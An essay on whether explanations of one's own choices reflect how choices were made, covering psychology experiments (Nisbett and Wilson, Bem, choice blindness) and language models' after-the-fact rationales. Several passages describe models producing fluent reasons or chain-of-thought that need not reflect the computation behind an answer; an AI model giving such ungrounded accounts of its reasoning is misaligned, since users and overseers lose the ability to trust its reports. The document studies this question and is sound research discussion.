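# Self-Reported Deliberation as Evidence of How a Choice Was Made

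## What a report of deliberation claims

Self-reported deliberation is a speaker's own account of what the options were, what counted for and against them, and why one was chosen. People give such accounts when asked why they did something. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce them too, in much the same words. Psychologists and philosophers have long asked whether such accounts are good evidence of how a choice was actually made. AI researchers have taken up the question more recently, and they can investigate it by examining a model's internal workings.

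*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, opens with several questions, including "Why did you take that job?" Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people answer this question by looking inward. Suppose a woman who had two offers replies, "I compared the salaries, then thought about the commute, and in the end I took the smaller firm because I'd learn more there."

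Now suppose a user pastes two flat listings into a chat, mentions that he works in the town centre, and asks which to rent. The model recommends the one by the station. When he asks why, the model writes that it compared the rents, weighed the other flat's garden against its longer commute, and chose the station flat because of where he works. The two answers have the same structure, but different things may make them true, and a listener may have reason to give them different weight.

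### Four claims in one answer

Both answers claim that certain considerations were present. The woman did think about what she would learn, and the model's input did contain the user's place of work. This *presence* claim is usually the easiest to accept. Despite their doubts, Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know their own history, current sensations and focus of attention, and know their plans and feelings better than an observer does. In the model's case, anyone can read the prompt, but finding out which information is active at a given point inside the network requires instruments.

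The word "because" adds a much stronger claim, that the consideration caused the choice. It implies that if the woman had expected to learn just as much at the other firm, she might have gone there. But a consideration can be in mind without affecting the choice. Perhaps a friend worked at the smaller firm and she would have joined it whatever the training was like. Researchers can test the model directly by deleting the sentence about the user's job, running the model again, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. They can then restore the sentence and swap the order of the two listings. If the swap changes the recommendation and the deletion doesn't, the recommendation depended on the order of the listings, and the commute was present but had no effect. Nobody can rerun the woman's life with one fact changed, so psychologists instead vary a factor at random across groups of people.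 They find that people often misidentify what influenced them.

A fluent explanation of a choice does not show how the choice was made. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues this about language models that researchers use to account for human decisions. A system could predict what people choose and attach a psychologically informed rationale to each prediction, but neither success would show that the rationale reflects what produced the decision. Wang calls such a system a predictor followed by a narrator. People who explain their own choices might work the same way.

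Both answers also make a claim about *order*, that the weighing came before the choice. But the woman may have decided during the interview, when she heard about the training, and compared salaries afterwards on the train home. In that case the prospect of learning did cause her choice, but her account of how she reached it is wrong. Sentences follow one another even when they describe things that happened at once. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares the gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation to a similar gap in people, whose brains run many processes in parallel while they experience and recount a single sequence.

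An account can also put thoughts in the right order and still leave out their cause. Nisbett and Wilson mention an acquaintance who tried to describe how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he first thought of his uncle's last name, which happens to be the same. Both thoughts very likely did occur in that order, but this doesn't explain how he recalled the uncle's name.

The "I" expresses the last claim, *authorship*, which is that the speaker made the decision. Suppose the flat-hunting service runs an ordinary ranking program over the listings and gives the winner to the language model to write up. The rents and the commute were present and determined the ranking, and the program applied them in the order the model's text gives, but "I chose" is still false of the model. Conversely, the woman may have made the decision herself but be wrong about every reason she offers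 for it.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't carry over to the rest, even though the claims are partly dependent. A consideration can't have caused the outcome, for example, unless it was part of the process.

### How a language model produces such an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns the lists of numbers it receives into new lists, called activations. One trip through the stack (a "forward pass") gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls the draw. The software nearly always draws the most likely token at low temperature, and draws unlikely ones more often as the temperature rises. So the same model,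 given the same question, can recommend the station flat on one run and the garden flat on the next.

A model explains an earlier answer using the same loop that generated the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the explanation as a separate computation, consisting of further forward passes over a text that now includes the answer. Those passes can draw on activations from earlier positions in the text, so they might reuse whatever drove the answer, but this isn't guaranteed. They could also produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone, and the user would read the same words in both cases.

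In chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. That text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Determining whether it does in a given case requires an experiment.

A model learns the words it uses to report deliberation during training, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes stage by stage. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens from books, web pages and other material, nearly all of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions. To make an assistant, developers fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here dialogues in which a user asks and an assistant answers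 well. Often they follow this with preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and the training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. These people see only the text, not the model's internal states, so they cannot reward a self-description for accurately describing those states.

Šekrst could show how much of a model's self-description these later stages supply, because the developers of the OLMo 2 models published the training text for each stage. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a web-scale collection that stands in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues for fine-tuning. Those dialogues amount to some 0.65 billion tokens, against four trillion in pretraining. So a small, deliberately chosen body of text taught the models how to speak about themselves. (These are small models,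 of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and commercial developers rarely publish enough for anyone to repeat the count.)

To get behind the text, researchers use a few basic tools:

- A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some piece of information, say which flat is cheaper, off the activations.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.
- Ablation removes or blanks out a component or direction, to see what the model does without it.

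At this level too, information can be present without causing the choice. A probe may find the rent in the activations at a layer where nothing downstream uses it. Eftekharizadeh stresses that the information may not be what the model used, even if intervening at that site changes the output. Steering and ablation come closer to testing a cause, because they involve changing something and observing the effect. But any sufficiently large disturbance changes the output somehow, so it is useful to compare their effects with those of an equally large disturbance unrelated to rent.

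### When the answer is evidence

Suppose a listener wants to know whether the commute drove the model's recommendation, and all he has is the model's statement that it did. Two numbers decide what the statement is worth. One is the hit rate: how probable is this statement if the commute did drive the choice? The other is the false-alarm rate: how probable is the same statement if it didn't? The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio. With $R$ for the report and $C$ for the claim that the commute drove the choice,

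$LR = P(R \mid C) \,/\, P(R \mid \text{not } C)$

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the odds of $C$ after hearing the report equal the prior odds (the prior probability that $C$ is true divided by the prior probability that it is false) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Say the listener starts at 0.3, because several other features of the flats could have tipped the balance. Say also that the model would cite the commute 80% of the time when the commute drove the choice, and 60% of the time when something else did. Then the probability after the report is

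$(0.3 \times 0.8) \,/\, (0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 \approx 0.36$

The model's clear, relevant, confident reason raises the listener's probability from 0.30 to 0.36. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1 and everything else stayed the same, including the report's wording and hit rate, the probability would rise to $0.24 / 0.31$, or about 0.77. The difference comes entirely from how often the model would have produced that sentence anyway.

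Courts face the same problem with witnesses. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, evaluates testimony using the probability that a witness would report an event if it happened and the probability that they would report it if it didn't. It divides the second probability by the first and suggests reading the result as a kind of lie factor. In the flat example, the lie factor is 0.75 in the weak case and 0.125 in the strong one. The name is a little unfair to honest speakers, because sincere mistakes also raise the factor.

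There are good reasons to expect a high false-alarm rate from language models. Their training text is full of people explaining decisions, such as how rent, light, noise and the commute led them to pick a flat. A model trained on such text can produce a fitting reason for almost any recommendation, however it was reached. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discounts models' self-reports partly for this reason. It uses the term "gaming problem" for the general difficulty that the usual signs of a mental property stop being reliable once they are plentiful in the training data. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) adds that many applications do not require the written reasoning to contribute to the result, so the text often describes a process that the system did not carry out.

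People have a similar problem, though they have less material to draw on. Nisbett and Wilson propose that someone explaining a response consults a set of causal theories, many of them supplied by the surrounding culture. Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because of the people there. They suspect he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. An outsider with the same theories could have offered the same reason without attending. Likewise, "I'd learn more there" is a sensible reason for choosing a job, and the woman who followed her friend to the smaller firm might give it with complete sincerity.

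The theories are often right, which complicates matters. The man at the party may well have enjoyed it because of the people. His report would then be *accurate*, meaning that it matches what happened. It would not be *grounded*, meaning that the process it describes caused it, so that a different process would have led to a different report. Nisbett and Wilson call such successes "incidentally correct". Šekrst makes a version of groundedness a condition on treating any machine self-report as testimony, and illustrates it with a tape recording of someone announcing rain: a listener who plays it learns nothing about today's weather, even if it happens to be raining. (Introspection, on a fairly minimal definition, requires a report to be accurate and grounded; stricter ones, such as Li's in *Introspective Interpretability*, also require the speaker to do better than an outsider with equal resources.)

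Experimenters can sometimes measure something close to the likelihood ratio. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered models of seven and eight billion parameters with a vector for pain, then compared their reports with those they gave on the same text without the vector. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the models never named pain. In the remaining one, a Llama model named it in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 without. That is a ratio of 4 to 3, but the counts are too small to distinguish it from 1. An injected pain vector is very different from a reason for choosing a flat, but the comparison has the right form because it counts reports on the same text with the state present and with it absent.

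Researchers can also design the task so that guessing fails. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), they generated preferences at random and trained a model on choices that followed them. They then asked the model to state numerically how much each attribute counted, which they had not trained it to do. Common sense about what people usually want doesn't help when the preferences are random, so a model that was merely producing something plausible would be unlikely to answer correctly, as in the 0.1 case.

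In ordinary life, people occasionally give reasons unusual enough to be good evidence of how they chose. If a woman says she took a job because the lobby smelled like her grandmother's kitchen, that isn't standard career advice, and few people would offer it unless something of the sort had happened. Few would offer it even if it had, but the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. A hit rate of 0.08 with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 is as strong evidence as 0.8 with 0.1.

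Each answer makes several claims, and each claim has its own likelihood ratio. The woman is very unlikely to have mentioned the training at the smaller firm without having known about it, so her answer is strong evidence that the consideration was present, but it can be weak evidence that the consideration caused anything. People say "I decided" about almost any choice that ends with their own signature, so the phrase by itself does little to establish authorship.

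A report with a ratio near 1 is uninformative, but it may still be true. At a ratio of exactly 1, the listener should believe what he believed before, and he keeps any good grounds he had for thinking that the commute drove the recommendation. If his prior is 0.9, the weak report from the example raises it to about 0.92, so the report is very probably true even though he has learned almost nothing from it. A report counts against the claim only if its ratio is below 1, and leaving out the commute can have that effect. On the same numbers, a model omits the commute 20% of the time when it was the cause and 40% of the time when it wasn't, so the omission lowers a prior of 0.3 to about 0.18.

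Šekrst applies the same reasoning to a model's claims and denials of consciousness. The OLMo 2 assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to the plain question, and claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to set its guidelines aside. Training produced the denials as well as the claims, though sceptics tend to dismiss only the claims for that reason. A denial that the model would give regardless of its internal state is no better as evidence than such a claim. If both are discarded, the answers give no evidence either way about whether the model is conscious.

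## Explaining one's own behaviour by inference

The social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people often find out what they think by noticing what they do. He called this self-perception theory, and restated it at length in 1972. For example, a man with no strong feeling about brown bread may say he likes it because he notices that he is always eating it. Bem limited the claim to cases where inner cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret. A man with toothache feels the pain directly and doesn't have to infer it from the fact that he is holding his jaw. When the cues are weak, Bem thought, a person is in much the same position as anyone else who is watching him.

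### Bem's simulations

Bem wanted to explain some results that most of his colleagues attributed to cognitive dissonance. According to that theory, which Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s, someone who does something he dislikes for too little reward feels discomfort, and relieves it by deciding that the thing wasn't so bad. Festinger and Carlsmith published the best-known demonstration in 1959. Students did some very boring tasks, then were paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, the students paid $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

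Bem's explanation left out the discomfort. The student remembers praising the tasks and considers why he might have done so. If he was paid twenty dollars, the money explains it, but a student paid only one dollar concludes that he must have liked the tasks a bit.

To show that this inference was enough to produce the result, Bem described the experiment to people who had taken no part in it. Each heard what one student had done, what he had told the next person and how much he was paid, then estimated how much he had liked the tasks. The estimates were higher for the student paid $1 than for the one paid $20, just as the students' own ratings had been. Nisbett and Wilson quote the principle Bem drew from this kind of result, that if participants' reports don't differ from observers', there is no need to assume that participants draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

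How well observers' answers match participants' answers depends on what the experimenter has the observers concentrate on. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who concentrated on the person in the experiment reproduced the answers of participants whose attention was on themselves, while observers who concentrated on the situation reproduced the answers of participants whose attention was directed outward.

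Participants also seem to have had an advantage over observers, since they knew what they thought before the experiment began. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Bem and McConnell tested whether people kept that knowledge. People wrote essays against their own opinions, and many shifted toward the position they had argued for. Bem and McConnell then asked what their opinions had been a week earlier. People in the control group remembered accurately, but those who had shifted reported their new opinion as the one they had held all along.

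Goethals and Reckman found a more dramatic effect in 1973, when they studied high-school students' views on busing for racial integration. In each discussion group, a well-prepared confederate argued against the students' shared view, and most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it. They then recalled having opposed it from the start, even though the experimenters had said they would check these recollections against the original questionnaire. No student said that the discussion had changed their position.

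Some results also fit poorly with Bem's account. In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people who were afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up at slides that signalled an electric shock and stayed level at slides of snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were irrelevant, as if they had concluded that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when the experimenters asked how frightened they were of snakes, their answers didn't reflect that conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson found the same gap between behaviour and self-report in most of the studies they could compare. If participants were inferring their attitudes from their behaviour, they often couldn't report the inference or even its result.

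### Stockings and detergent

Bem's theory mainly concerns what people think or feel. Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people know what caused a response. People claim to know this when they add "because" to a report.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by at a shop took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, said which was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried look. (The effect was a lucky find. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying to influence people's choices with smells, which didn't work.)

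In another study, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to make particular answers more likely later. A student who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had given each answer, they almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

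About a third of the students did accept that the pairs had probably influenced them, once the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson checked this by calculating an awareness ratio for each target word:

$\text{awareness ratio} = \dfrac{\text{students who reported an influence}}{\text{students whom the pairs influenced}}$

They estimated the denominator by taking the number of students who gave the target after learning the relevant pair and subtracting the number who gave it without learning the pair. The ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, no students noticed a real influence, and for others, far more students claimed an influence than could have been affected.

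People also credit causes that had no effect. In a third study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

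Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, which would normally be a reason to discount the error rate. They also admit that they picked badly, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect and many that they expected to have no effect did. Their predictions were about as accurate as the participants' reports.

### What the observers add

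Their argument has three premises:

1. People often misstate what caused their responses, missing real causes and naming ones that had no effect.
2. Observers who only hear the situation described name the same causes, and make the same mistakes.
3. Observers have no access to the participants' minds, but they do share the participants' general theories about why people do things.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that participants use those theories as well, and do not report by looking inward.

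The first premise couldn't establish this by itself, because people with real but unreliable access to the causes of their choices would also make many errors. Accuracy is equally inconclusive, as the example of the man at the party showed. Separating the possibilities requires an observer control, which compares people's reports with outsiders' guesses about the same causes.

Nisbett and Wilson report the fullest example, an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether she was attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, flexible and intelligent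 she seemed, then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers, who read no file, answered questions such as how much knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

For each rating, Nisbett and Bellows correlated the average reported influence of the factors with the observers' average guesses, and with the actual effects.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
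|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The participants were very accurate about the intelligence ratings, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Most people know that academic credentials are supposed to make a person seem intelligent. The participants were not at all accurate about the other ratings, and the observers made much the same errors.

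I think the liking row is more informative than the intelligence row because participants and observers were wrong in the same way, and a shared theory is the obvious candidate for explaining that. In the intelligence row, where both groups were right, the participants might have looked inward and found the answer that the observers guessed.

Psychologists had usually counted a correct report as a sign of awareness. Based on these results, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test, in which the report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. A report that adds nothing to that guess has a likelihood ratio of 1 for a listener who already knows the public facts.

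### Objections to the tests

Each correlation in the table is between averages and covers only five factors. A participant who says that the spilled coffee put her off may be right about herself, even if it endeared the applicant to someone else and the average effect was zero. Each participant also read only one version of the file, so she couldn't compare her reactions to different versions. In 1978 Smith and Miller criticised the statistics, reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data, and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never define the "processes" that people supposedly can't report. Without a definition, a defender of that claim can reclassify any accurate report as knowledge of something else. Smith and Miller recommended asking when people have access, rather than whether they do.

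*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the observer control is a confounded test, and that demand characteristics, or cues about what the experimenter wants to hear, could account for the data. Psychologists sometimes check for such cues by describing a procedure to outsiders and asking how they would respond. If the outsiders' answers match the participants', the participants may have been doing what seemed expected. Nisbett and Wilson use nearly the same comparison, but take a match as evidence of shared causal theories. They accept that demand could have contributed to results like the one with the Updike passage, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

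In a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences, Newell and Shanks argue that a fair test of awareness should be reliable, take place during the behaviour or straight after it, and give people good conditions for remembering. It should also cover information that bears on the decision, and it is doubtful that the stockings study did this. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may hold off on the first items they see in favour of later ones. Suppose a shopper works from left to right and switches to the new pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. Position then affects her choice only through the order of her comparisons, and she is right to say that she compared the stockings for quality. A shopper who says that her pair had a finer weave is still wrong, however.

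Ericsson and Simon gave a broader account of when verbal reports are reliable in a 1980 paper and a book they revised in 1993. They proposed that people can report the information they are currently attending to. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem, without trying to explain himself, is therefore a fairly good source on the steps he goes through. If he reports afterwards, he relies on memory and may fill any gaps by inference. Answering a question about causes can require information he never attended to, and then he can only infer the answer.

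Nisbett and Wilson asked most of their questions within minutes or seconds of the response, so forgetting can't explain much of the error. The kind of question matters more, since they mostly asked what had influenced people and seldom what had gone through their minds. They concede that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. They say experimenters would have to interrupt the process to show that, or tell people beforehand to watch how they were thinking.

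Thinking aloud has limits too. A shopper who thought aloud as she moved along the row might say that one pair felt soft and the next a little softer. This would be a good record of her thoughts, but it wouldn't include anything about position.

### Comparing reported weights with choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices where people plausibly do attend to what matters. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute. They also read descriptions of three common shortcuts and rated how much they had used each. A separate group chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of the films they picked.

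The researchers then worked out the weights from the choices. In the standard model, a home's value is the weighted sum of its attributes,

$V = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_9a_9$

where each $a$ describes the home on one attribute and each $w$ is the importance of that attribute to the chooser. If someone keeps giving up space to avoid traffic, the fitted weight on traffic will be large compared with the weight on size. Morris and colleagues also fitted models with shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest. They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew, and it recovered both.

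Only 40% of these participants used the full weighted sum, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used. Fitting that model to people who decided differently could have produced weights they never used and made their honest reports look like mistakes.

For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in a second study that gave each participant a different set of choices, and 0.57 for films. Around half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, so they could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. Excluding everyone who used only one attribute lowered the averages to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

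Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

These figures could still reflect inference, as Bem would have pointed out, because participants had just watched themselves make 100 choices. So Morris and colleagues ran a much more demanding observer control than the one in the crisis-centre experiment. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices, then estimated that person's weights and method. The researchers paid the observers, but not the original participants, for accuracy.

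The participants still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Their reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights for homes and five times as much for films. They were also better at naming the full method, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

This is good evidence that the participants knew something that their choices didn't reveal to an outsider. They may have had direct access to the process, or they may have known their own tastes. A man who hates traffic noise could have predicted his weight on traffic before he saw any homes. Morris and colleagues tested a version of this second explanation and found that observers did no better when they resembled their participant demographically, but two people of the same age and background can feel very differently about traffic.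 Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct control for studies of this kind, asking people for their weights before they make any choices. If reports given after the choices predicted the fitted weights no better than reports given before them, we wouldn't need to suppose that people had observed themselves weighing anything.

The fitted weights also summarise 100 choices, so a participant can be right that traffic mattered most to her overall but wrong about why she turned down a particular home. And the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which people rarely do when shopping for stockings.

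Even so, the results surprised many decision scientists. Before seeing the results, 147 of them read a description of the homes task and predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value. Senior faculty were furthest off, guessing 0.32 on average.

By contrast, a more recent study of food choice found little agreement between what people said mattered most and what their choices implied. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices implied was most important, while picking at random would give about 11%. The study differs from the earlier work on homes and films in several ways that could have lowered the figure. Twenty-seven choices are few for separating the influence of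 nine attributes, counting only exact matches on the top attribute ignores near misses, and people who rank sugar or protein first may be thinking of how they ought to eat. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the high correlations for homes hold for all everyday choices.

### Which reports to trust

The studies mostly cover different causes, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest. People report fairly accurately how much they cared about the visible features of the options, at least when they have compared those features repeatedly and know to pay attention. They are bad at reporting influences that don't look like reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially likely to miss the effects of the order and position of options, contrast with whatever came just before, and anchors (earlier figures that pull an estimate toward them). They also expected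 people to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen. For example, a colleague's never saying hello may give someone the impression that she dislikes him, but he may attribute that impression to a remark she once made.

The woman with two job offers could therefore be a decent source on whether training mattered more to her than salary, but a poor one on whether interviewing at the smaller firm second helped that firm. Her account would probably also become less accurate with time, since she may forget what she considered and fill in the gaps with the reasons people usually give for choosing a job.

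Training can help people report accurately how they make judgements without giving them access to the mental process itself. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could partly describe how they weighed test scores or company earnings, and suggested that these professionals were remembering rules from their training. If so, a stockbroker might describe a colleague's judgements just as well as their own. The source of the description may not matter to a client who only wants to know what drives the recommendations.

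A speaker's confidence is a poor guide to whether he observed the causes of his behaviour or inferred them. Psychologists call the mistaken impression of having observed them directly the introspection illusion. Nisbett and Wilson attribute it partly to a lack of corrective feedback. For example, an insomniac who blames stress can always find some, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that he must have been exhausted. In a study by Morris and colleagues, participants' scores on questionnaires about self-insight didn't predict how accurately they reported their choices. Experiments on choice blindness show that people can even feel they are remembering their reasons when they explain a choice they never made.

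## Reasons given for choices never made

When someone sincerely explains a choice by something that didn't produce it, psychologists call the explanation a confabulation. Suppose the woman with two job offers joined the smaller firm because of her friend, but tells people she went there for the training. If she knows that the friend was the reason and would rather not say so, she is lying. If the friend's influence never occurs to her, and the training just seems the obvious reason, she is confabulating. (Nobody can easily check whether a language model is sincere, so for models the word covers any fluent explanation that doesn't come from the real cause, provided nothing suggests an aim to deceive.)

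In an honest error, the person's account still comes from the deliberation that took place. A person may really have compared two salaries and now remember the gap as bigger than it was. Her account is wrong, but she wouldn't be giving it if she had never made the comparison.

Rationalising often overlaps with confabulation. Someone who rationalises makes a choice, then looks for respectable reasons for it, and may come to believe that those reasons led her to choose. She could be partly right, since they may have influenced her a little, and this makes confabulation hard to prove in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate real causes by comparing groups, which left room to argue about any individual. An experimenter can avoid that problem by getting people to explain a choice they didn't make, because no true reason exists for them to guess.

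### The split-brain interpreter

The best-known early cases come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a patient they called P.S. two pictures at once: a chicken claw, visible only to his left hemisphere, and a snow scene, visible only to his right. He picked related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, hadn't seen the snow, but P.S. explained without hesitation that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up an explanation for whatever the body has done.

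Later researchers have questioned how completely split-brain surgery divides the mind. In 2017 Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate where an object had appeared on either side of their vision, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. Split-brain patients are also few and had severe epilepsy before the operation, so conclusions drawn from them about how healthy people explain themselves are risky.

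### The swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, studied the same thing in healthy people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

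Participants pointed out only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes swaps they claimed in a later interview to have noticed. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and Hall's group called the effect choice blindness.

Some of the explanations can't have been about the original choice. For instance, a participant might say he chose a woman because he loves blondes, when he had chosen the dark-haired one. Others can only have been about the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Many, such as a remark about the woman's nose, could have applied to either face.

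In a second paper, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues looked for differences in language between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. They ran the task with 80 new participants, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After dropping those trials and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. They counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, nouns and adjectives. They also counted first-person pronouns, which liars tend to use less.

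Only two of more than thirty measures differed between explanations of swapped and actual choices, and only when the experimenter had encouraged people to keep talking for up to a minute. In that condition, people explaining swapped choices used slightly fewer nouns and fewer positive adjectives. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 reports, and neither would remain significant after the usual correction for running so many tests. The measures were sensitive enough to detect more than twenty differences between the men's and women's explanations.

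So a listener can learn almost nothing from the wording of an explanation about whether the speaker made the choice. In a commentary on the paper by Johansson and colleagues, Moore and Haggard go further and suggest that people may explain their real choices by the same process they use to explain choices they never made. But similar wording is weak evidence for that. Someone who says "nice eyes" about the woman she picked may be reporting what attracted her, while someone who says it about the other woman may be describing the photograph in her hand. The participants who explained their choices of homes better than observers did must have known something about how they chose.

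### Whether people notice the swap

These experiments count a swap as undetected if the participant doesn't mention it. But participants may notice a swap and keep quiet because they assume they made a mistake or don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 64 participants in two experiments while they chose between pictures. Pupils widen with surprise, and the participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials, whether or not they said anything. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the swaps but hesitate to report them.

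The evidence is weaker for swaps that people never reported, even when asked afterwards to identify them. In the first experiment, only 11 participants provided pupil data for such trials. Pupils may also respond to things people haven't consciously noticed, and these participants looked at the swapped picture for five seconds before explaining their choice, which gave them a good chance to spot the change. Still, if Grassi and colleagues are right, some apparent confabulators knew they had the wrong photograph and praised it anyway to be polite, which is closer to telling a white lie.

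Forgetting doesn't fully explain the effect either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, and were then shown three of their ratings, each altered by three points. They missed nearly 41% of the alterations. But when the experimenters told them about the changes and asked for their original ratings, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. The original judgement was mostly still available, even though many people had just defended a different one.

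*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which Rebouillat and colleagues used a brain-computer interface to study choice blindness. Misleading feedback influenced people's reports more when their internal evidence about the decision was weak. This supports the view that an explanation may combine traces of the real decision with whatever other information the speaker has.

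### Swapped judgements of AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped people's choices in the kind of comparison that developers collect for preference training. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and selected the better answer in each pair. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. They could no longer see the answer they had actually selected.

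The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 let all four pass. Wu then had raters judge which answer each justification was about:

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the answer the worker had selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Of the 182 justifications that raised no objection, only 42 (23%) were clearly about the wrong answer. Another 69 (38%) fit the worker's real choice, which Wu interprets as implicit memory. The workers may have retained part of their original judgement without realising that the page contradicted it. Alternatively, some may have barely looked at the page and typed the reason they already had in mind, which would be a genuine report of a real choice, entered under the wrong answer. Either way, the workers' failure to object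 to 91% of the swaps doesn't mean that they confabulated 91% of the time.

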